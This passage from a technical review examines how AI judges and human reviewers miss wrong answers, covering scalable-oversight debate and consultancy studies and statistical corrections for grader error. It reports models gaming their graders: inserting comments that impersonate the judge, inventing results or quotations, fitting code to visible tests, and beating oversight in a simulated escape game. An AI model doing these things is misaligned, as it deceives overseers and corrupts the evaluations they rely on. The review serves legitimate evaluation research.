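But a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't always predict how well it will work in training. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned before choosing between two human-written stories were more accurate than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the judges that answered immediately produced the better story-writing model, going by each model's peak rating. The two kinds of judge had also been trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

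Even an accurate judge can reward worse answers if its instructions are incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger models compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original. These judges preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78% when they didn't. The trained model covered more topics, but its answers were longer and less accurate. Over 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and very little to mistakes it should avoid.

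## Weak judges of strong models in scalable oversight research

Few of the judges in these training experiments were much weaker than the models they graded. Researchers who study scalable oversight, the problem of how a weaker judge can supervise a stronger AI system, deliberately use much weaker judges because people may one day have to check work they couldn't do themselves. Most of their experiments use questions with two possible answers and either a consultancy or a debate format.

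### Consultancy and debate

In consultancy, one model argues for one of the answers, and the judge can question it before choosing. Researchers normally assign the consultant its answer, which is wrong half the time. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and the judge reads the exchange and picks an answer.

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge chooses the right answer. In consultancy, it combines two kinds of error. If agreeing with the consultant counts as a pass, the true-positive rate (TPR) is how often the judge agrees with a consultant arguing for the right answer, the false-positive rate (FPR) is how often it agrees with one arguing for the wrong answer, and

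accuracy = ½·TPR + ½·(1 − FPR).

This is the same as balanced accuracy. Researchers also report the consultant's win rate, which is how often the judge agrees with it overall:

win rate = ½·TPR + ½·FPR.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

FPR = ½ + win rate − accuracy,

so a study that reports both figures also contains the FPR.

A debate judge has only one error rate, because picking the wrong answer also means rejecting the right one. If its accuracy is 80%, the wrong answer wins 20% of the time. Unlike an ordinary grader, the judge can't be lenient toward every answer, so its error rate isn't directly comparable to a false positive rate.

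### Do stronger consultants mislead judges more?

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested both formats with questions about science-fiction stories. The consultants and debaters could read the story, but the judges saw only their arguments and quotations, with the genuine quotations marked.

| Judge | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
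|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Under consultancy, the TPR exceeds the FPR by 2 × accuracy − 1. For the model judge, this difference was only 8 points, so it agreed with wrong consultants almost as often as with right ones. For the human judges, it was 56 points, so their FPR was at most 44%.

Khan and colleagues then made the consultants more persuasive, mainly by having each one write several arguments and using the one that another model rated most convincing. As the consultants' win rate rose, judge accuracy fell. Whenever that happens, the FPR must rise by the increase in win rate plus the decrease in accuracy. For example, if the win rate rises from 60% to 70% and accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, the FPR rises from 50% to 65%, while the TPR rises only from 70% to 75%.

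This is some of the most direct evidence in the oversight literature that an FPR can rise with a model's skill. Khan and colleagues suggest that the consultants already argued well for right answers, so they had more room to improve when arguing for wrong ones. They added a theoretical point at a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy when fitting a line to the data, which may exaggerate the slope. But they also found directly that consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more from the selection than those arguing for right ones.

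However, the experiment varied how persuasive the models were. Choosing the most convincing of several arguments doesn't help a model answer more questions correctly, so the experiment doesn't show what happens as the true success rate p rises. The judges also couldn't see the story, whereas a grader can usually see the whole task.

### Stronger debaters

In the same study, Khan and colleagues also compared 20 debaters built from four models. Here the effect was reversed, and judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations.

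The benefit was smaller across a wider range of questions. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four models, three of them weaker, served as judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. Stronger debaters also made judges more accurate, mostly on tasks where the judge couldn't see the source article. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the choice of debating model made little difference.

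Judges often did about as well by answering the question themselves. On text questions with no hidden article, debate clearly helped only GPT-3.5. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better without the debate, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged debates between copies of itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied whether debate gives a weaker judge more accurate verdicts on a stronger model's answers. Later papers summarize its finding as showing that, without training, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

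The best format may also depend on how weak the judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of debating. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. Results from model judges may not apply to people, either. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people and weaker models respond differently to debate.

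### Assigned errors and honest mistakes

Ordinary grading is closer to consultancy than to debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this comparison for a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer, and Zhou uses the term "consultancy-like" for training with a reference-free judge's verdict as the reward. However, a model being graded normally gives its best answer, and nobody assigns it a wrong one to defend.

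Kenton and colleagues (2024) approximated this with "open consultancy". They kept only the consultancies in which the consultant was assigned the answer it had given when asked directly. Judges were about equally likely to agree with the consultant whether its answer was right or wrong. In grading terms, the FPR was close to the TPR, so a judge's approval was almost no evidence that an answer was correct.

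The consultant chose the right answer on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images. If the judge passed right and wrong answers at the same rate, 12%, 16% and 29% of the passed answers would be wrong, the same as without a judge.

The judges agreed with wrong answers more often when the consultant had chosen them than when the researchers had assigned them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions on which consultants chose wrong answers were harder than average. The judge may also have been inclined toward the same wrong answer. Developers train these models to be honest, which may make them less effective at defending an answer they would not have chosen. Experiments with assigned errors may therefore understate how often judges pass honest mistakes. However, a consultant tries to persuade the judge, while a model that is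 simply solving a problem may not.

Accuracy is an even worse guide to the FPR when the consultant chooses its own answer. A judge that agrees with everything always has an FPR of 100%. Its accuracy is 50% if the researchers assign the consultant right and wrong answers equally often. If the consultant chooses, the judge's accuracy equals the consultant's, so replacing a consultant that is right 70% of the time with one that is right 90% of the time raises the judge's accuracy by 20 points without changing its FPR.

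A consultant's strength doesn't always affect how easily it misleads a judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), model judges assessed claims about Covid and climate much less accurately when the consultant was wrong. But weak and strong consultants swayed the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B, equally.

An opponent helps judges catch honest mistakes. In "open debate", one debater defends the answer it would have chosen itself, and the other argues against that answer. Kenton and colleagues found that judges rejected far more wrong answers in open debate than in open consultancy, which lowered the FPR, but also rejected somewhat more right ones, which lowered the TPR.

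### Training against a weaker judge

Neither 2024 study used reinforcement learning to train models against the judge. Kenton and colleagues did so in their 2026 experiment with competition-style math, and they argue that exploitation of the judge gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model. Their judge solved about 66% of the problems itself. The model started slightly below that and peaked at about 73%, so the judge was at most about 7 points behind.

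The reward is essentially the share of the judge's votes that pass the answer, so score inflation must have grown once the reward was rising and accuracy was falling. Some of the model's tactics were unrelated to mathematics. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained these comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the course of training.

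Kenton and colleagues scored the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for a judge that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Like Cohen's kappa, the MCC combines both kinds of error and depends on how many answers are correct, so a falling MCC doesn't prove that the FPR has risen. The FPR probably did rise here, since Kenton and colleagues describe the model as learning to write wrong answers that the judge accepted.

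To weaken the judge further, they turned off its reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Exploitation sped up, but this doesn't show that the gap between the judge and the model matters more than the judge's own quality.

Adding a critic slowed the exploitation. The researchers trained the same model both to solve problems and to argue that the solutions were wrong. The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. With the weakened judge, letting the model reply to the critic raised accuracy further, almost to the level reached with the normal judge and a critic.

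But critics can also exploit a judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, including against correct solutions. They got better results by penalizing critiques over a limit of 50 to 150 words. Even then, critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. A critic can therefore lower the FPR while causing the judge to reject more correct work.

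Human evaluators have a similar weakness. Kenton and colleagues cite *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, by Wen and colleagues, as evidence that training on human feedback can encourage convincing but factually flawed answers. Like the experiments with model judges, this evidence concerns the effect of training, not of capability.

### Oversight as a contest between ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how often oversight succeeds for a given difference in capability. They treat it as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a model trying to get past it, called the Houdini. Each model gets an Elo score for each role, a rating calculated from wins and losses, as in chess. A Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H with probability

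1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The Guard wins half the time if the ratings are equal, and about 9% of the time if it is 400 points behind.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which model's answer they prefer. Greater general capability helped much more in some roles than in others. In debate, where the judge is the Guard, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at defeating the judge. In a game about finding hidden faults in code, the Houdinis gained more from being stronger.

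At a general gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game in which players try to identify a hidden killer), 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI system. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

These estimates assume that oversight can happen in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, and every stage has to succeed. Adding a stage makes each one easier but adds another chance to fail. Suppose general capability helps both roles equally, and the game gives the Guard a 300-point advantage. A single stage across a 400-point gap leaves the Guard 100 points behind, with a 36% chance of success. Two stages of 200 points each leave it 100 points ahead, so it has a 64% chance at each stage and a 41% chance overall. With three stages, the overall chance drops to 38%. Engels and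 colleagues choose the number of stages that gives the highest overall chance.

The percentages are therefore predictions about a chain of games and can't be converted into FPRs. The finding about debate may also have a simpler explanation. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard as the judges improved, so the stronger judges may have known more of the answers.

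The code game contains something close to a false positive rate (FPR). The Houdini has to alter a program so that it still passes its original tests but gives a wrong output on an input the Houdini chooses. The Guard then inspects the code. More capable Houdinis won more often, but only because they were more likely to produce a working fault. The Guard was no more likely to miss a working fault when a more capable model had written it.

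The win rate can rise while the FPR stays the same. For example, if a weak model produces 20 working faults in 100 attempts and a strong model produces 60, and the Guard misses a quarter of each, the weak model wins 5 games and the strong one wins 15. The win rate triples, but the FPR on working faults is 25% for both. The actual results are evidence against a general rise in the FPR, although the faults were simple, often obvious to people, and inserted on purpose.

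### Deceptive agents of different sizes

In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) report a clearer decline in judge performance. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters as both agents and judges. In some runs the agent was deceptive, for example by inventing a result after failing to get a real one. Model judges were 78% to 85% accurate on runs by the 7B agents and 62% to 71% on runs by the 72B agents.

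The researchers also built a formal checker, FormalJudge, which stayed between 91% and 96%. A language model breaks the task into simple facts and extracts them from the record of the agent's actions, then a theorem prover checks whether they satisfy the requirements. In one example, a user wants to spend at most $800 on a trip and have the hotel booking start on the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750, but books a flight that arrives on March 16 and a hotel from March 15. The checker compares the dates and rejects the trip, regardless of what the agent says about it.

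Each agent size had 200 deceptive and 200 honest runs, so the FPR and the false accusation rate add up to twice the share of wrong verdicts. Their sum was 30 to 44 points for the smallest agents and 58 to 76 for the largest. But the accuracy figures don't show which rate grew. If accuracy falls from 80% to 65%, the FPR could have risen from 20% to 50% while the false accusation rate stayed at 20%, or the other way around. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues think the larger agents' deceptions were more convincing, which would mean a higher FPR.

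Their other results are less consistent. The next table gives Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy as an ordinary model judge on three benchmarks.

| Agent | Deception | Safe behavior | Following constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 62% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69% | 60% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67% | 53% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 63% | 57% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 58% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 72% | 63% |
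| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 58% | 74% |

On the deception benchmark, this judge's accuracy falls steadily as the Qwen agents get larger, even though the judge is stronger than all of them. On the constraint-following benchmark, two of the three newer or proprietary agents were the easiest to judge. Model size isn't the same as the true success rate, and accuracy on these benchmarks may also change with the share of an agent's runs that are bad. The formal checker did best on all three benchmarks. Its accuracy was above 90% on deception, except for Gemini 3 Pro, where it was just below 90%, and ranged from 64% to 84% on the other two.

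When the researchers sorted runs from the other two benchmarks by type of deception, they found that simple omissions were harder to detect than invented evidence or long false explanations, which left more traces. This makes it less certain that larger agents fooled the judges by being more sophisticated.

Three frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5 itself, set the reference labels by majority vote. If an agent fooled most of them, its run counted as good, and a judge that passed it was marked correct. If stronger agents fooled them more often, the judges' measured false positive rate on those agents' runs would be too low.

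### Reviewers who expect the answer to be right

Human judges may pass more wrong answers simply because they know a model is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people difficult questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and told them the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". The model was right on 75% of the questions.

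In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each after talking to the model. They got 71% right, slightly less than the model would have scored alone. Some had first seen arguments for both answers, which didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy but helped on the questions the model had got wrong, much as open debate had helped Kenton and colleagues' judges.

In the second study, 106 people read the model's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Afterward, they were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. Offering some participants a bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent it. Participants were right on 73% to 74% of the questions, and a separate group of 10 who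 researched the questions without seeing the model's answers averaged 73%.

Both studies used models of fixed capability, so they can't show whether the false positive rate rises as models improve. But they suggest it could also rise because reviewers who expect a strong model to be right may need more evidence before they reject its work. Even an unbiased reviewer would behave this way.

Suppose a reviewer passes any answer that is more likely right than wrong, and notices a warning sign that is twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones. If the model is right half the time, the warning sign lowers the chance that this answer is right to 33%, and the reviewer rejects it. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the chance falls only to 67%, so the reviewer passes the answer. The reviewer passes the stronger model's answer despite the same warning sign because that model has a better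 record, even if its mistakes are no harder to see.

This effect should also make reviewers pass more of the stronger model's correct answers. Researchers can reduce it by hiding which model wrote each answer, as long as reviewers can't recognize the model from its style.

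## Correcting scores when grader error differs between models

Researchers who know a grader's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) can work backward from the graded score to the true success rate p. Rogan and Gladen's correction solves the identity graded score = TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p) for p:

p = (graded score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The correction works well when both rates are right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* simulated a judge with an FPR of 30% and a TPR of 90%, using 1,000 graded answers and 200 that people had also checked. The corrected score's 95% confidence interval contained the true success rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. The raw score's interval almost never did.

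In that simulation, the grader had the same error rates on the checked answers as on the graded ones. The correction works even if the two sets contain different shares of right answers, so in principle researchers can measure the error rates on a weak model and use them to correct a strong model's score. But the corrected score will be inaccurate if the grader passes a larger share of the strong model's mistakes than of the weak model's.

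### A decision that flips

Suppose a company will adopt a new model only if it solves at least 55% of a set of tasks, and the grader gives it 62%. On an older model's outputs, the grader had a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10%. With those rates, the corrected score is

(0.62 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 61%,

and the company adopts the model. If the FPR on the new model's own outputs is 30%, the corrected score is

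(0.62 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 49%,

and the company should have turned it down.

The decision changes at an FPR of about 22%. The company can calculate this break-even rate before checking any outputs, and it may not need an audit if the rate is implausibly high. Here, 22% is plausible, since one judge in Zhou and colleagues' grid had an FPR of 32% for one model and 83% for a stronger one.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* derives the error that comes from using another model's rates. In the terms used here, it is

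[p·ΔTPR + (1 − p)·ΔFPR] / (TPR − FPR),

where Δ is the new model's rate minus the old one's, and the rates in the denominator are the old ones. In the example, the error is 12 points. The raw score was about 13 points too high, so the outdated correction removed less than 1 point of the inflation.

The same change in FPR distorts a very strong model's score less, because that model gives fewer wrong answers. At a true success rate of 90%, a 20-point rise in FPR would make the corrected score only 2.4 points too high, while a 5-point change in TPR would shift it by 5.3 points. For such a model, changes in how often the grader accepts right answers therefore matter more.

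### Two similar models, different error rates

A grader's error rates can differ a lot even between models of similar capability. *Bias and Uncertainty* compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, chosen for their similar accuracy, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The grader, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right answer.

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma's lead |
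|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Raw judge score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Corrected, using Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |
| Corrected, using each model's own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 points |

(The estimates are medians over many resamplings of the data, so the leads don't exactly match the differences between the columns.)

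Gemma was the better model, but its raw score was well below Qwen's, and correcting both scores with the judge's rates for Qwen more than doubled the error in the comparison. The difference in FPR, 65% for Gemma and 61% for Qwen, contributed little. The error came mainly from the judge passing 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

Using each model's own rates removed most of the error in the gap, but the 95% interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, which was only about 9 points for Gemma, so small errors in the measured rates became large errors in the corrected score.

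Finding no statistically significant difference in a judge's error rates on two models doesn't make it safe to correct both models' scores with the same rates. On math questions, where the two models were almost exactly equal, the paper found no significant difference in the judge's overall quality on the two models. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, up from 4.6 in the raw scores.

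This formula works worst for coding agents that can run the visible tests, because the TPR and FPR both approach 100%. If the graded score is 98% and the TPR is 100%, the corrected score is 60% with an FPR of 95%, but 50% with an FPR of 96%. When both rates reach 100%, the graded score is 100% for every value of p, so no correction can recover p.

### What it costs to measure the rates again

To avoid relying on an older model's FPR, the company in the example could have people check 100 of the new model's wrong outputs. If the grader passed 30 of them, the standard error of the FPR would be

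√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) = 4.6 points.

An error in the FPR changes the corrected score by (1 − p)/(TPR − FPR) times as much, which is 0.78 here. Ignoring all other sources of error, the corrected score therefore has a standard error of 3.6 points and a 95% interval of 42% to 56%, which still includes the 55% threshold. Bringing the top of the interval down to 55% would take about 150 wrong outputs.

The other sources of error matter too. *How to Correctly Report* gives the variance of the corrected score as

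[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − p)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²,

where s is the graded score on n tasks, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right outputs that people checked. With 500 graded tasks and 100 checked outputs of each kind, the standard error is 5.2 points, and the interval widens to between 39% and 59%.

If reviewers will check some of the new model's outputs anyway, they may not need the correction formula. They could ignore the grader and use the share of checked outputs that are right. Or they could calculate that share separately for the outputs the grader passed and those it failed, then weight the two figures by how common passes and failures are among all the graded outputs. The next table compares these options for 200 randomly chosen outputs, assuming the grader has also graded so many others that the graded score has no sampling error.

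| How the 200 checks are used | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Measure the TPR and FPR, then apply the correction | 3.9 points |
| Ignore the grader | 3.5 points |
| Measure how often passes and failures are right | 2.6 points |

So the standard correction does slightly worse here than ignoring the grader. *How to Correctly Report* shows that for the correction to do better, a grader that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be correct on at least 85% of each, and on more than that unless p is close to 50%. None of the seven graders the paper tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

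Weighting by verdict gives the smallest error because it uses both the human checks and the grader's verdicts on the unchecked outputs. In the example, it gives an interval of 44% to 54%, which is enough to settle the decision. But it works only if the checked outputs come from the model being scored. The share of passed answers that are right depends on how often the model is right, so a share measured on one model doesn't apply to a stronger one, even if the grader's error rates do.

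PPI++, a related method, starts with the accuracy that people measured on the checked outputs. It adjusts this figure by a fraction of the difference between the grader's score on the full set and its score on the checked outputs. The fraction shrinks as the grader gets worse, so with a useless grader the method uses only the human checks. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about 10 too many.

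Stronger models also produce fewer wrong outputs to check. To find 100 wrong outputs, reviewers must check about 200 from a model that is right half the time, but about 1,000 from one that is right 90% of the time. Checking only 200 of the stronger model's outputs will turn up about 20 wrong ones. If the true FPR is 30%, the FPR measured from those 20 has a standard error of 10 points, but this adds only 1.6 points to the standard error of the corrected score. An audit can therefore be large enough to correct a strong model's score but far too small to show whether its FPR is higher than a weaker model's.

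All these methods treat the human checks as correct. Suppose the grader passes 30 of 100 wrong outputs, and reviewers accept 10 of those 30 as right. They will record 90 wrong outputs, 20 of which passed, for an FPR of 22%. That puts the corrected score at almost 55%, which doesn't help the company. If stronger models' mistakes are also harder for people to see, an audit will understate the rise in FPR it is meant to measure.

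### Bounding the error rates

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to get more information from a small audit. Their method searches for the combination of p, TPR and FPR that best fits the grades on a few outputs that both people and the judge have graded, and on many more that only the judge has graded.

The larger set alone can't identify the combination of success rate and false positive rate (FPR). A graded score of 62% fits a success rate of 61% with an FPR of 10% just as well as a success rate of 49% with an FPR of 30%. Human checks are needed to tell these possibilities apart, and with few checks, chance can push the estimated error rates to implausible values.

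Shen and colleagues therefore restrict each rate to a range before searching. They treat every value as equally likely at first, update on the checked outputs, and keep the middle 75% of the resulting distribution. If the judge passed 30 of 100 wrong outputs, the FPR must lie between about 25% and 36%. With a TPR of 95%, that corresponds to a true success rate between 44% and 53%. The range narrows as people check more outputs. (Shen and colleagues count failures as positives, so their TPR is the share of wrong outputs that the judge catches, which is 1 − FPR here.)

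The restriction helped modestly on data about toxic comments and unsafe answers, lowering the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more human checks would achieve. Shen and colleagues also divided the outputs into three groups by the judge's confidence and estimated separate rates for each group. This lowered the error by up to about 30%, equivalent to about 40% more checks.

Their ranges come from the evaluated model's own outputs, so the method makes an audit more efficient but doesn't replace it. If the grader had passed 10 of 100 wrong outputs from an older model, the same calculation would give a range of about 7% to 14%, which excludes the new model's 30%. Shen and colleagues prove that when researchers fix the rates at slightly wrong values, collecting more data doesn't remove the resulting bias, so grading more outputs only makes the wrong estimate look more precise.

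Grouping tasks can make an older model's error rates usable for a newer model if the FPR differs only because the two models fail different tasks. In the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, the grader passed 10% of wrong answers on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones, whichever model wrote them. The weak model's overall FPR was 25%. The strong model solved 60 tasks but scored 73%. Correcting that score with the weak model's overall FPR gives 64%, while correcting the easy and hard tasks separately gives the true 60%. But Zhou and colleagues found that the FPR rose with capability even on the same problems, so grouping by task won't remove the whole difference.

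Readers can judge a correction only if they know where its error rates came from. *Bias and Uncertainty* recommends that researchers report both error rates for each model with confidence intervals, the number of checked outputs, and whether the models shared one set of rates. Kim and colleagues found that some pairs of models share far more errors than others, which is a reason to measure the rates for each pair of judge and model. When the rates differ or the judge is poor, *Bias and Uncertainty* advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favorable result.

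### Why extra judges help less than expected

Another option is to lower the FPR itself by requiring several judges to approve an answer. If each judge passes 30% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, two judges together pass 9% and three pass 2.7%. But some wrong answers are harder to spot than others, so those that get past one judge tend to get past the next.

Suppose that of 100 wrong answers, every judge passes the same 20, and each judge has an independent 12.5% chance of passing each of the other 80. One judge passes 30 on average. If an answer is accepted only when two judges both pass it, about 21 wrong answers are accepted on average, and adding more judges can't reduce that below 20.

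Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a judge, and k judges all pass it with probability αᵏ. The group's FPR is the average of αᵏ over the model's wrong answers. When α varies between answers, this is larger than the kth power of the average α. The table gives Han's figures for a model that is right half the time, judges that never reject right answers, an average FPR of 30%, and a correlation of 0.3 between two judges' verdicts on the same wrong answer.

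| Judges that must all approve | False share of passes, independent errors | False share of passes, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Assuming that five judges err independently understates the false share by a factor of about 20. These figures are calculated from a model of the judges rather than measured, and the true correlation may be higher or lower. Researchers need at least two verdicts on each wrong answer to estimate the correlation. Han points out that the wrong answers should come from the model being evaluated, because a judge may easily catch planted mistakes but miss the ones that model makes naturally.

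Every added judge can also reject right answers. If five judges each have a TPR of 95% and make independent errors, all five approve only 77% of right answers. Han shows that extra judges can also make the approved answers less reliable. This happens when fewer right answers than wrong answers pass almost every time, even if a single judge passes right answers more than twice as often as wrong ones.

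Using judges from different companies may not help much. Han cites a finding that nine frontier judges from seven model families together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Rao and Callison-Burch (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 2026) tested whether judges of a different design would make different mistakes. They compared ordinary model judges, which reason before answering, with two "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer. The judges made 5,003 decisions about whether, or how well, a piece of work met one rubric criterion, and the researchers checked these against human labels.

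The two kinds of judge made largely the same mistakes. When Jev, one of the decision models, was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the ordinary judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a two-stage system that keeps the decision model's verdict when that model is confident and otherwise uses an ordinary judge's verdict. Accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when they set the confidence threshold using the human labels, which nobody could do in practice. More expensive judges in the second stage didn't improve on that. The main benefit was lower cost, because the ordinary judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

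Some of this agreement may not be shared error. Many of the criteria used rating scales, and the human raters may have followed conventions that the rubrics didn't state. If the judges all rated an essay one level lower than the human raters did, they would count as making the same mistake. The comparison also doesn't show whether judges share more errors when a stronger model wrote the work, though this is plausible because Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models grow more capable.

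### Matching the remedy to the error

If extra judges miss the same errors as the original ones, a different source of evidence is likely to help more. Correct reference answers, held-out tests and reviews of the transcript (the record of what the model did while working) each address a different cause of false passes.

| Cause of the false pass | Correct reference answer | Held-out tests | Transcript review |
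|---|---|---|---|
| The judge doesn't know the right answer | Removes it | Remove it where the output can be run | Helps little |
| The code has a bug that the original tests miss | Seldom applies | Remove it if they cover the bug | May catch it |
| The model wrote code to fit the visible tests | Seldom applies | Usually catch it | Catches it if the reviewer notices |
| The model copied a published solution | Doesn't help | Don't help, because the copy works | Catches it if the copying is visible |
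| The answer is right but the reasoning is flawed | Doesn't help | Don't help | Catches it if the reasoning is visible |

Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest that the most direct way to correct the errors judges share with the models they grade is to give the judge a correct reference answer. This works best when a task has a single short answer. A software problem can have many valid fixes, and a judge that compares each one with the developers' fix may reject good alternatives.

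Held-out tests suit code better because they check what a program does. They are also the natural choice when agents can revise their work against the visible tests. But they help only if they check behavior that the visible tests don't, and even good ones can be too strict or miss some shortcuts.

Transcript review is the only one of the three that can distinguish a copied fix from an original one. It works only if the reviewer notices the cheating, and Zhong and colleagues' model monitors missed many cheats on larger coding tasks. Evaluators also have to decide how to score runs in which they find cheating, and this choice greatly changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

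When a model can exploit the check itself, evaluators can also repair the check. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had one model repeatedly search for ways to pass a task's tests without doing the task and repair the weaknesses it found. Stronger models that hadn't taken part then got far fewer wrong solutions past the repaired tests, and they solved the tasks legitimately about as often as before. So evaluators don't always need a model as strong as the one they are testing to make a check harder to exploit. Models could still beat the repaired tests, though, especially when they could read them.

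To choose between these remedies, evaluators can sort a sample of wrongly passed outputs by cause. They should do this separately for weak and strong models, because the causes may differ. For example, tests that look only for broken code would have missed most of the problems that maintainers found in newer models' patches in METR's study. Any remedy also changes the grader's TPR and FPR, so evaluators who still want to correct the score must remeasure both.
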